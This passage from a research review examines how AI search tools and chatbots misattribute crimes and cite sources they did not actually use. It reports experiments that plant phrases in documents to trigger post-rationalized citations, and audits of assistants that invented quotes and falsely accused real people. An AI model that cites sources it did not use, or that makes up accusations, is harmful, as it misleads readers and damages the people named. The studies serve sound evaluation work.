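None of these results measures how often a checker notices that a sentence accuses the wrong person. Researchers can test this by changing one name in a correct sentence and seeing whether the score falls. In *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) had people plant one error in each of 889 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The researchers assigned the type of error for 693 of these, and in 128 of those, the error replaced a subject or object with something else from the same article. These edits are similar to replacing Adam with Rita, although some changed an amount instead of a person.

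Ma and colleagues measured two things. "Consistency" is the share of pairs in which the faulty summary scored lower than the original. AUROC, here given as a percentage, measures whether the scores separate faulty summaries from correct ones across different articles. Three of their 12 scorers got these results on the 128 pairs:

| Scorer | How it works | Consistency | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Counts matching word pairs | 66% | 53% |
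| BARTScore | Estimates how likely a language model is to write the summary from the article | 93% | 64% |
| QAFactEval | Compares answers to questions about the summary and the article | 91% | 78% |

BARTScore usually scored the correct version higher when given both. But an AI search tool has no corrected copy of its answer to compare, so AUROC is closer to the real task. By that measure, even the best scorer failed to distinguish many faulty summaries from correct ones. Wrong pronouns and other unclear references were even harder to detect, with no scorer above 62%.

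Most scorers caught errors more easily when the wrong word came from outside the article. Google's AI Mode falsely named the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s designer as a suspect and cited eight pages that didn't contain the designer's name, so searching those pages for the name would have caught the error. The false answer about Rita is harder to catch because the article it cites contains her name.

Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They built a long report on 25 subjects and altered about 60% of its claims in 19 ways. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then compared 624 claims with their cited pages. On average, the judges rejected roughly 86% of the claims that credited something to the wrong person or organization, which was among the hardest types of error to detect. They rejected almost all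 claims that stated the opposite of the truth. Simply naming the wrong person was a separate type of error, and the judges caught it at a rate between these two.

The judges also wrongly rejected many supported claims, from 18% for the most lenient judge to 47% for the strictest. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support. At that rate, 110 of every 1,000 claims would be unsupported, and a judge that caught 86% of them would find 95 and miss 15. If it also rejected 18% of the 890 supported claims, it would raise about 160 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because real errors may be easier or harder to catch than planted ones.

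Other checkers can be too strict as well. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined 50 sentences that MiniCheck had flagged in résumé summaries and concluded that most were acceptable paraphrases. If most of the warnings a newsroom receives are false alarms, its editors may stop reading them carefully and overlook the correct one about Rita.

Bibliographies provide a different test of wrong names. *HALLMARK* (2026) checks whether references are genuine, not whether they support a claim. It reports that checkers working alone caught at most 25% of references to real works with swapped authors, and that GPT-5.1 did better when it could use a database tool. The exact rates are imprecise because there were only 12 such references. But the result fits a wider pattern, since a real title with one wrong name looks mostly correct.

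*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes the same difficulty with checking whole sentences and proposes checking smaller units of fact. The false sentence about Rita contains three such units: someone faces a charge, the charge is defrauding a widow, and the person charged is Rita. The article supports the first two but not the third, so the checker can identify the name as the error.

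A good test for crime news would also include citations that are wrong but plausible. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) does this for legal documents. In its easiest examples, the wrong citation comes from an unrelated case. Harder ones use another case from the same document, and the hardest change only the page number. A news version could cite another report on the same trial, or cite the right report but swap the names of the defendant and the reporter.

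### Counting errors by the harm they do

ALCE, AttributionBench and the study by Ding and colleagues count all unsupported claims in a single total. The studies by Ma and colleagues and by Leung and colleagues report results by type of error, but their types don't distinguish between naming the wrong musician and naming the wrong murderer. Citation recall, like D-FActScore, rises when well-supported sentences are added to an answer, even if the false charge against Rita remains.

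A simple improvement would be to calculate citation recall separately for sentences that accuse a named person. Researchers could also report how many false accusations a checker accepts, because an average over all claims can hide them. Both changes would require a new set of crime summaries labeled by people, but not a new kind of checker.

The harm should also affect how sure a system must be before it shows a sentence. Let p be the probability that the sentence has support, B the benefit of showing a supported sentence and H the harm of showing an unsupported one. Showing it is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, or

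p > H / (H + B).

If the harm of a false accusation equals the benefit of a correct one, the threshold is 0.5, which is also MiniCheck's default. If the harm is, for example, 19 times the benefit, the threshold rises to 0.95. The formula works only if 95 out of 100 sentences that score 0.95 have support. AUROC can't show this, because it measures only whether supported claims tend to score higher than unsupported ones. A developer would have to check the scores against labeled accusations from real crime reports.

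## Whether the cited page produced the claim

Suppose a model writes that prosecutors charged Adam with defrauding a widow, and links the sentence to Rita's article. The article supports the sentence, so a checker would approve the citation. But the model may have written the sentence from what it learned in training and added the link only because the article matched, and the finished answer would look the same either way.

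A citation is faithful if it points to a source that the model in fact used in producing the claim. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), van Dort and Heuss separate this from support with two questions: "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" Rita's article allows every combination of answers:

| | The article caused the claim | The article did not cause the claim |
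|---|---|---|
| The article supports the claim | The model read in the article that prosecutors had charged Adam | The model learned of the charge in training and attached the article afterwards |
| The article does not support the claim | The model misread the byline and falsely wrote that Rita faced the charge | The model falsely accused Rita because of an association from training and attached the article afterwards |

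The distinction between correct and faithful citations comes from Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. They call a citation faithful only if the source supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. Only the first case in the table meets both conditions. Considering the conditions separately helps in tracing a false accusation, because an article can cause a claim that it doesn't support.

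Post-rationalization means attaching a source to an answer the model already had. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model could produce "Berlin" from its training and then look for a document containing that word. If it cites a document that names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but unfaithful, because the answer didn't come from that document. It might also cite a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife, which doesn't support the answer.

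### Planting words in another document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, Cohere's 104-billion-parameter model, which was trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and collected its cited answers. Then they copied a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone doesn't support any claim, so a model that cites documents for their content should ignore it.

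Among answers that repeated the phrase, Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random document, 57% when the search had returned it but the first answer had not cited it, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else. According to the paper's abstract, up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized. This overstates the result, because the test documents, unlike ordinary ones, had been altered to attract a citation.

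*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control with nothing planted. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

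This happened for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based sets of questions, or about one in eight overall, and for 2.9% on a set drawn from other web pages. Without the planted words the rate was zero. Documents that the answer had already cited for another sentence were cited 79% to 90% of the time with planting, but the planted words don't explain this rate, because the researchers had selected these documents for being cited and the model cited them every time without planting. When only citations attached to the same claim were counted, the effect was 11 to 20 percentage points.

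Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that once the words are in the document, a model told to answer from the documents could instead be following its instructions when it cites those words. They did not read a sample of cases to see how often this explanation fits these results.

News pages may accidentally include words about other stories. Suppose an article about a burglary carries a link headed "Adam charged with defrauding widow", and the program that extracts the article's text keeps the link's text too. A model that chooses citations by matching words could then cite the burglary article for the charge against Adam, and a reader who followed the citation would find a story about a different crime.

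Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other teams had trained from it with such rewards. None was measurably more faithful, and one was about three percentage points worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points. It gave every model the same five passages, so it doesn't show how the agents cite when they run their own searches.

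### Tracing a citation inside a model

These experiments observe a model from outside. Van Dort and Heuss looked at the internal calculations of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model as it decided whether to cite. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. For "What is the capital of Uganda?" the relevant document read "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

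The researchers then copied some of the model's intermediate values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. They measured how strongly the model preferred to write an opening bracket, which begins a citation, over a period, which ends the sentence. If D is that preference, the effect of a patch is

score = (D with patch − D irrelevant) / (D relevant − D irrelevant).

Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying one component's values into the irrelevant run raises D from −4 to −2, the score is 2/8, which means the component restores a quarter of the difference.

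Citing depended on more than one component. Disrupting a single component in the middle of the network removed more than 60% of the behavior, but restoring a single component typically brought back only 10% to 30%. An early step matched the name in the question with the same name in the document. Although the word "Uganda" in the question was the same in both runs, swapping the model's internal values at that word between runs was enough to start or stop the citation. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among those with the greatest effect.

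Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run alongside answering as a separate process that relies on shallow cues. Consistent with this view, strengthening the relevant components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct. But they did not trace how the model produced the answers, so the two processes could still overlap. They also studied one small model, mostly with one short document at a time. On questions that needed several documents, the same kind of adjustment raised the share of answers citing exactly the right ones from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

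If larger models also match names when they cite, they could cite an article about someone else with the same name. A question about Adam the cellist, for example, could lead a model to cite Rita's article about another Adam. Similarly, a question about a reporter could lead a model to cite an article because the reporter's name is in the byline. Van Dort and Heuss tested neither situation.

### How often the answer comes from training

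In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) estimated how often models answer from training while citing a passage. They found a date or number that appeared both in a model's answer and in the five passages it had received, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that repeated the false value had used the passages, while one that gave the original value had relied on training. The researchers discarded answers that gave neither value.

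When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. The answer is wrong, but its citation is faithful because the model took the year from the passages. For the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the same model wrote the correct year, 1977, and cited three passages for it, even though the passages gave 1952.

The main test used 800 questions per model:

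| Model | Parameters | Claims from training | Share of those claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% | 94% |

The four models with at least three billion parameters attached citations to claims from training about as often as to claims from the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no help in telling where a claim came from.

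The rates depend on how far the false value is from the truth. By default, the researchers shifted a date by 18 to 40 years. With a shift of two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion-parameter one. With a shift of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%, respectively. Abbas and colleagues accept that it is sensible for a model to reject an impossible date, so the lower figures probably better reflect ordinary use.

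About a quarter of the 14-billion-parameter model's answers repeated the false value but also included the true one and an objection that the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues had not planned for these answers and counted them as coming from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

An early version of the test changed the passages but not their titles. A model could take the true year from the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and the researchers would wrongly conclude that it had answered from training. Correcting this cut the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model from 18.7% to 8.2%. A similar test on a news article has to change the headline, captions and tags along with the text.

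Entailment checkers could not distinguish claims that came from the cited passage from claims that came from the model's training. Four checkers, applied to the answers of all six models, had an average AUROC of 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from training picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That is a good reason to expect checkers to fail in ordinary use, when unaltered passages support both kinds of claim, but it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the true value from every passage. A claim from training therefore contradicted the passage it cited, and a good checker should have flagged it. The low scores mostly show that these checkers miss a changed date, much as others miss a swapped name.

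Abbas and colleagues' own detector compares the model's predictions with and without the passages at the disputed word. It averaged 0.79, which was still too inaccurate to make warnings worthwhile when false alarms and missed cases count equally. It falls short because it detects what a model learned rather than what the model used to answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce 220 of the values without any passages, but in 191 of those cases it still followed the altered passages.

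The tests covered dates and numbers but not names. All six models are small and date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Rates rose with size among the Qwen models, but nobody knows whether that continues in the far larger models used in commercial search.

### Changing the name of the accused

Substitution should work for names too. Suppose a developer gives a model Rita's article and asks who is charged with defrauding the widow. The model answers "Adam" and cites the article. The developer then replaces "Adam" with "Bruno" everywhere in the text the model receives, including any other reports on the case, and asks again.

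| New answer | Likely source of the name |
|---|---|
| "Bruno" | The altered text |
| "Adam" | Training, or a mention the developer forgot to change |
| "Bruno, although other reports name Adam" | The altered text, with a conflicting name from training |
| No name | Unclear |

If the first answer had falsely named Rita, the developer should change the reporter's name instead. If the byline now reads "By Olga" and the new answer falsely accuses Olga, the accusation came from the byline, even though a byline is not evidence of guilt. If Google saved the text that AI Mode received, it could run this test on the false answer about the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s designer by putting an invented name in the illustration credit.

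The test doesn't work when the question already contains the name, because the model can copy it from there. That is a serious limit, since many people discover a false accusation by searching for their own names, as Martin Bernklau did. A tester can instead change another detail, such as the person's age. Copilot falsely described Bernklau as a 54-year-old defendant. If that age came from a court report, changing it to 61 there should also change it in the false answer.

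Answers also vary from run to run, so a single comparison can mislead. The developer should repeat both versions and calculate

effect = Pr(answer names Adam | original text) − Pr(answer names Adam | altered text).

If the model names Adam in 18 of 20 runs with the original text and in 3 of 20 with the altered text, the effect is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75.

Outsiders can't properly test a commercial search engine by altering the cited page, because they can't edit the pages in its index. They can paste an altered article into a chatbot, but this skips the extraction and ranking steps where the error may have started. A newspaper could change its own page, but it can't publish a false name for a defendant for the sake of a test.

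### Deleting a source

Deleting a passage and asking again often fails to identify the cause when several sources say the same thing, though it seems simpler than substitution because nobody has to invent a replacement. If three newspapers print the same agency report about Adam, removing any one of them leaves two, and the answer stays the same. Each report then appears to have no influence, although together they may have produced the claim. Deletion also gives the model no alternative, whereas substitution makes it choose between two names. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison, deleting one passage at a time only weakly distinguished claims that came from training from those that came from the passages, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.67.

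Testing every combination of sources would solve the problem of duplicates but quickly becomes impractical. For an answer based on 26 pages, the average for ChatGPT in Chen and Koudas's study, removing one page at a time takes 27 runs. Trying every combination would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a compromise that removes random sets of sentences and estimates each sentence's contribution from the results. This takes 32 times as much computation as writing the original answer, can still miss duplicated sources, and finds no source for a fact the model took from its training rather than the text. Abbas and colleagues found that, on Qwen2.5-7B, the method did no better than chance at identifying where a claim came from, though it was not designed for that purpose.

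Removal tests also suggest that sources the answer doesn't cite can influence it. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes one question with ten retrieved documents, in which one cited document had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output when removed. This result is less striking because the method normally sets the threshold for influence at the median, so at least half the documents pass it. The method also measures influence largely by how many words change, so a rewording can count even if every fact stays the same.

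*Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) offers better evidence, though from only 25 questions. The researchers tested AI agents that explore a graph of linked people, places and things. Their basic agent visited about 12 items per question and cited two. With nothing removed from the graph, it answered 19 questions correctly. It answered 9 correctly after the researchers removed the items it had cited, and 21 after they removed the same number of other items at random, so the cited items clearly mattered to its answers.

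However, the citations did not point to all the evidence the agent used. A second version of the agent had to submit its evidence before its answer. When the researchers removed everything except the items it had originally cited, its score fell from 20 correct answers to 7.

### What the cause means for the accused

Whether the cited page supports a claim matters more to readers than whether it produced the claim. If an answer correctly reports the charge against Adam and links to an article that confirms it, readers aren't misled even if the model learned of the charge in training. An answer that falsely accuses Rita misleads them whether or not her byline caused the error. A newsroom or developer with money for only one kind of check should test whether cited pages support the claims.

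The cause of a false accusation determines which remedy can work. If a newspaper wrongly printed that Adam had confessed, and the system took the claim from that article, correcting the article should fix the answer once the system fetches the new version. Correcting it won't help if the claim came from an uncited copy on another site. Rita has no mistake to correct, because her article is accurate. Her newspaper could remove her byline, but she would lose credit for her work, and taking down the page would deprive readers of a true report.

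If a false claim comes from a model's training, the accused person can't fix it by getting a web page corrected. An operator can correct or delete the documents that a system retrieves, but this doesn't change what the model has learned, according to DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), the joint guidance of Germany's data protection authorities on retrieval-augmented systems. The guidance also warns that a model may tend to repeat what it learned and disregard the documents when the two conflict.

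Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself, and it falsely said he was a convicted murderer who had killed two of his children. It mixed this with true details such as his home town. According to *AI hallucinations* (2025), by noyb, the privacy group that filed a complaint for him, ChatGPT stopped making the accusation after OpenAI had it search the web for information about people. But noyb argues that the false information may still be in the model. If so, ChatGPT could repeat it when it answers without searching. The false answers about Bernklau came back after they had disappeared, though nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether training was the reason.

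Someone in Holmen's position can try a crude removal test by turning off web search, if the product allows it, and asking again. If the accusation disappears, it probably depended on a retrieved page. If it remains, the model can produce it from training alone, but this doesn't prove that training produced the original answer. In Abbas and colleagues' study, models that had taken claims from the passages they were given produced the same value for 10% to 60% of those claims when the passages were removed.

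The same study suggests that correcting a page is more likely to work for little-known people. A correction replaces a false or outdated statement with a true one, much like the substitutions in the study. After the researchers changed the passages, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original value in only 2.9% of cases where it could not produce that value without the passages, compared with 13.2% where it could. A model has probably learned little about an obscure defendant like Adam, so if a jury acquits him and the newspapers update their articles, the answer will probably change too. A defendant in a famous case has more reason to worry that the model will repeat the old accusation and link to the article that corrects it.

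## How often news assistants get sources wrong

Experiments with small models and altered passages help explain how citation errors happen, but they can't show how often they occur in commercial products. Auditors try to measure that by asking the products about the news and checking the answers. No audit so far has been designed to count false accusations.

### Questions about the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on BBC stories, usually within a day of publication. On each of 14 days in February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions for each of six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with web search turned on, giving 12,600 answers in total.

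The chatbots chose the correct answer from five options 88% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash scored 96%, GPT-5 85% and the older GPT-4o mini 69%. However, people rarely provide possible answers when they ask about the news. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%.

Three language models then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the search had found nothing useful, and in another 33% it had found a source on the same topic with different details. "Entity misbinding", which means attaching a fact to the wrong person, organization or place, is the category closest to a false accusation. It accounted for 67 errors, or about one in 190 of all answers. In another 23 errors, the chatbot dropped or misapplied a qualifier, for example by confusing "proposed" with "enacted", a mistake similar to turning a charge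 into a conviction.

The one-in-190 figure comes from questions about all kinds of news, and the wrong "entity" could be a town, so it is not a rate of false accusations. A chatbot could also choose the wrong person only if one of the answer options named that person. Each error went into only one category. If a chatbot looked for Adam's trial, found a report on a different fraud trial and gave that defendant's name, the error would probably count as a search problem rather than a wrong entity.

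The researchers recorded which sites the chatbots cited, but not whether the cited pages supported the answers. Three of the six chatbots almost never cited the BBC, which restricts AI companies' access to its site, so their correct answers probably came from other sites with the same facts.

In a smaller test that is more worrying for crime news, the researchers planted a false detail in each of 100 English questions and added the option "Insufficient information to answer". In one question, the false detail was that a figure came from the Heritage Foundation, when the article had credited it to another organization. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88% to 19%, and Grok 4, the best of the four models tested, fell from 96% to 70%. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. When Martin Bernklau asked Copilot whether he was really a convicted father, his question also contained a false premise.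 Suzgun and colleagues caution that they wrote these questions to probe for weaknesses, so the results don't describe everyday use.

Two other tests from 2026 involved NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and sells its ratings. Huo's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports on one that NewsGuard ran with the US broadcaster NPR. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The false claims about Ashley MacIsaac appeared in a summary of this kind. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes the other test, in which 48% of 168 answers about elections cited a partisan site that resembled a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The test was about the choice of source, so the links may still have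 supported the answers.

### The EBU and BBC study

An older audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, had journalists judge full written answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC and published it in October 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each broadcaster asked the same 30 questions in May and June 2025, and some added their own. In all, 271 journalists evaluated 3,062 answers. The main results come from the 2,709 answers to the shared questions.

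The journalists rated each answer's accuracy, direct quotes, sourcing, separation of opinion from fact, and context. They also noted any opinions the assistant had added that a reader might attribute to the broadcaster. On each point they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The journalists didn't know which assistant had written each answer.

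These are the shares of answers with significant issues, with some percentages worked out from the study's raw counts:

| Assistant | Any issue | Sourcing | General accuracy | Quotes, in answers that had them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% | 12% |

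When errors in quotes are included, 20% of all answers had a significant accuracy problem.

Gemini's 76% rate of significant issues is mostly due to poor sourcing. In 42% of its answers, it didn't link to any specific page, which the EBU counted as a significant issue. In more than half, it named a broadcaster as its source without linking to that broadcaster's content. Yet it had the fewest significant problems with general accuracy. Without Gemini, the share of answers with significant sourcing problems would drop from 31% to 18%.

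The quote figures cover 1,053 answers. Some quotes appeared to be invented. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that the BBC couldn't find anywhere, and altered a third. Other quotes were real but attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT said Ukraine's president had called a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but those were a minister's words, and the page ChatGPT cited attributed them to the minister. In a report on a trial, the same mistake could present a witness's account as a confession by the defendant.

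Few of the study's examples concern crime. The BBC asked about Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration, but according to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The journalist who checked the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police". Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, asked Copilot about one of the country's biggest news stories, a doctor accused of abusing patients, and Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits.

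The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024. In its part of the new study, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, that drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in ten. The two rounds are also only roughly comparable because the BBC used paid versions of three assistants in the first and free versions in the second.

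Assistants also refused less often, declining to answer 0.5% of all the questions in the new study, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. That helps someone asking about the Norwegian doctor, but not someone whose question the sources don't answer, as in the case of the *Sydney Morning Herald*'s designer.

### Fourteen kinds of sourcing error

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the problems that the journalists found. It lists 14 kinds of sourcing error in five groups:

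| Group | Example from the study | Equivalent in Adam's case |
|---|---|---|
| Missing sources | Perplexity named five of Vladimir Putin's children without a source | The answer reports the fraud charge without a link |
| Irrelevant or unsuitable sources | Copilot cited a 2006 article for a vaccine trial "underway" in 2025 | After Adam's acquittal, the answer still relies on Monday's article |
| Sources that don't support the claim | ChatGPT gave export figures that weren't in either cited source | The answer falsely says that Rita faces the charge and links to her accurate article |
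| Sources that are hard to open or check | Gemini linked to NRK articles that had never existed | The link leads to a paywall |
| Misleading statements about the source | Perplexity presented news agency reports as a Belgian broadcaster's own work | The answer credits a newspaper but links to a different site |

The toolkit has no separate category for false accusations. Calling Rita the offender would also be an "incorrect representation of entities and relations", which the toolkit lists under accuracy, with the example of an answer that confused the Persian Gulf with the Gulf of Mexico. Libel comes under journalistic ethics, as does naming victims. ChatGPT, for example, named a young victim in a Norwegian trial whom the country's media had generally left unnamed. Such a name can be correct and still do harm, so checking whether the source supports it could miss the problem. The toolkit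 doesn't give the frequency of each kind of error, so it can't be used to work out how many answers accused the wrong person.

### Finding the article behind an excerpt

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, tested a narrower skill, identifying the article that an excerpt came from. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. For every excerpt, an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

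The tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the 1,600 queries. The error rate ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles, expressed doubt in 15 answers and never declined to answer. Only Copilot declined more often than it answered. Paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often.

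Some tools linked to copies on sites such as Yahoo News instead of the original article, and 154 of Grok 3's 200 links led to error pages. ChatGPT may now invent fewer links, since Chen and Koudas found none in 2026.

The Tow Center's rate can't be compared directly with the 12% of wrong answers in Suzgun and colleagues' study. Finding the source of a passage is a different task from choosing among five answers, so the lower figure doesn't show how much the products improved in a year.

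### Objections to these figures

The broadcasters in the EBU study chose the questions and employed the journalists who judged the answers. They also have a stake in the outcome. CBC/Radio-Canada, for example, is one of several Canadian media organizations suing OpenAI over copyright.

The EBU replies that it took its questions from real searches by the public rather than choosing them to make the assistants fail. It favored topics that most of the broadcasters had covered. Because it had to settle the list well in advance, it left out many fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to handle poorly. Still, the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of questions. Excluding sourcing problems, 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

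Hiding the assistants' names made the comparison between them fairer, but it couldn't prevent a bias against AI answers in general. Each broadcaster's project team checked every issue its journalists marked as significant. This should have removed some unfair ratings, but it wouldn't have found errors the journalists missed. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. The EBU acknowledges that differences in how journalists applied the scale probably explain part of this range. It doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

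The wording of the questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suggests Gemini may have responded by mentioning the broadcaster without using its articles. The request was meant to show how assistants treat broadcasters' work, and the journalists did not mark answers down for using other sources. But most people don't ask this way, so Gemini might make fewer false statements about its sources in ordinary use.

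The EBU's percentages describe the assistants as they were in mid-2025, and all the products have changed since. The EBU noted in its report that ChatGPT's free version had already moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and argued for more frequent testing.

The Tow Center acknowledged that few people use chatbots to trace excerpts. It defended the test on the grounds that ordinary search handles the task easily, and said that a tool that can't find the article should decline to answer or express doubt. It ran each query only once, so a second run could have given different answers.

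The newer study has weaknesses too. Suzgun and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to write the questions, and it then came first, less than a percentage point ahead of Grok 4. They advise against reading much into gaps that small. They also didn't have human readers answer the same questions for comparison.

### Why none of these is a rate of false accusation

The EBU's 45% is the share of answers with a significant issue, so a missing link counts the same as a false murder charge. The 20% with accuracy issues includes answers that named the wrong pope. Most of the questions were about politics, the economy and world events, and none of the shared questions the EBU printed was about who committed a crime. The rate of false accusations in answers about crime could be far below 20%, though it could be higher for some groups, such as court reporters who search for their own names.

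The study also left out the products behind the false answers about MacIsaac and the *Herald*'s designer. The EBU considered including Google's AI Overviews but found that Google often didn't show one for current news questions. AI Mode was not yet available outside the United States.

The error rate per answer also doesn't measure how many people are harmed. An assistant could give 500 users the same false answer about one reporter, or make one false statement about each of 500 people. The rate would be the same, but in the second case far more people would have to get an answer corrected.

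### What 3,000 answers can rule out

Suppose the journalists had looked specifically for false accusations in 3,000 answers and found none. If p is the true rate, the chance of finding none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/3,000 = 1/1,000.

If a system makes no false accusations in 3,000 answers, its true rate might be zero, but the sample is too small to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 false accusations in a million such questions.

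Finding a few cases would still not give a precise rate. If 3 of the 3,000 answers contained a false accusation, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 5,000 to one in 340.

The EBU's answers were also not independent, because most of them responded to the same 30 questions. If the danger depends mainly on the story, for example on whether the press has named the defendant, then asking about one story a hundred times reveals little about the others. For 30 stories without a false accusation, the same calculation gives

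(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, or p ≈ 0.095.

Almost one story in ten could then still lead to a false accusation.

To rule out an error rate above one in 100,000, auditors would need to check about 300,000 independent answers and find no errors. That is roughly 100 times the number of answers that the 271 journalists checked. Automatic checkers could reduce the work by picking out suspicious answers for people to read, but the count would leave out any false accusations the checkers missed.

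### A sample of people named in crime stories

It is more practical to test assistants on the people and stories most at risk. Auditors could start with a random sample of recent crime reports and list everyone named on each page, including the reporter, illustrator, judge, lawyers, witnesses and any companies. They would need enough reports in which the press withheld the defendant's name, plus some about people with common names and cases that ended in acquittal.

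For each report, the auditors would ask who committed the crime and who each person on the list is. Some questions should be neutral and others should presuppose guilt, because Suzgun and colleagues found that false premises make a big difference. The auditors would repeat every question on several days and test AI Overviews and AI Mode as well as the chatbots. They would also have to save the cited pages, since a newspaper may later change an article.

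Reviewers would compare each person's role in the answer with their role in the article. They should record role errors, identity errors and lost attribution separately, and note whether the answer presents a charge as a conviction. Two reviewers who work for neither a publisher nor an AI company should judge each answer independently, and the auditors should publish how often the two reviewers agreed.

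A sample chosen for its risks will overstate the average, so the auditors would have to weight the results by how often people ask each kind of question:

overall rate = Σ (share of questions of this kind × error rate for this kind).

Suppose 2% of questions about crime concern a suspect whom the press hasn't named, and one in 100 answers to those questions accuses an innocent person. These questions alone would produce one false accusation for every 5,000 questions about crime (0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002). AI companies know what their users ask but rarely publish it, so outside auditors might be able to report only the error rate for each type of question, not the overall rate.

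Such a test could also create a file of false accusations against real people. Auditors could limit this risk by using volunteers, reporting errors to the companies and leaving names out of the published data. Court reporters would be a good first group because they can easily recognize false statements about their own work. If 300 of them took part and no assistant falsely accused any of them, the same test could still find false accusations against as many as 1% of all similar reporters.

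## Design changes that keep claims about people tied to sources

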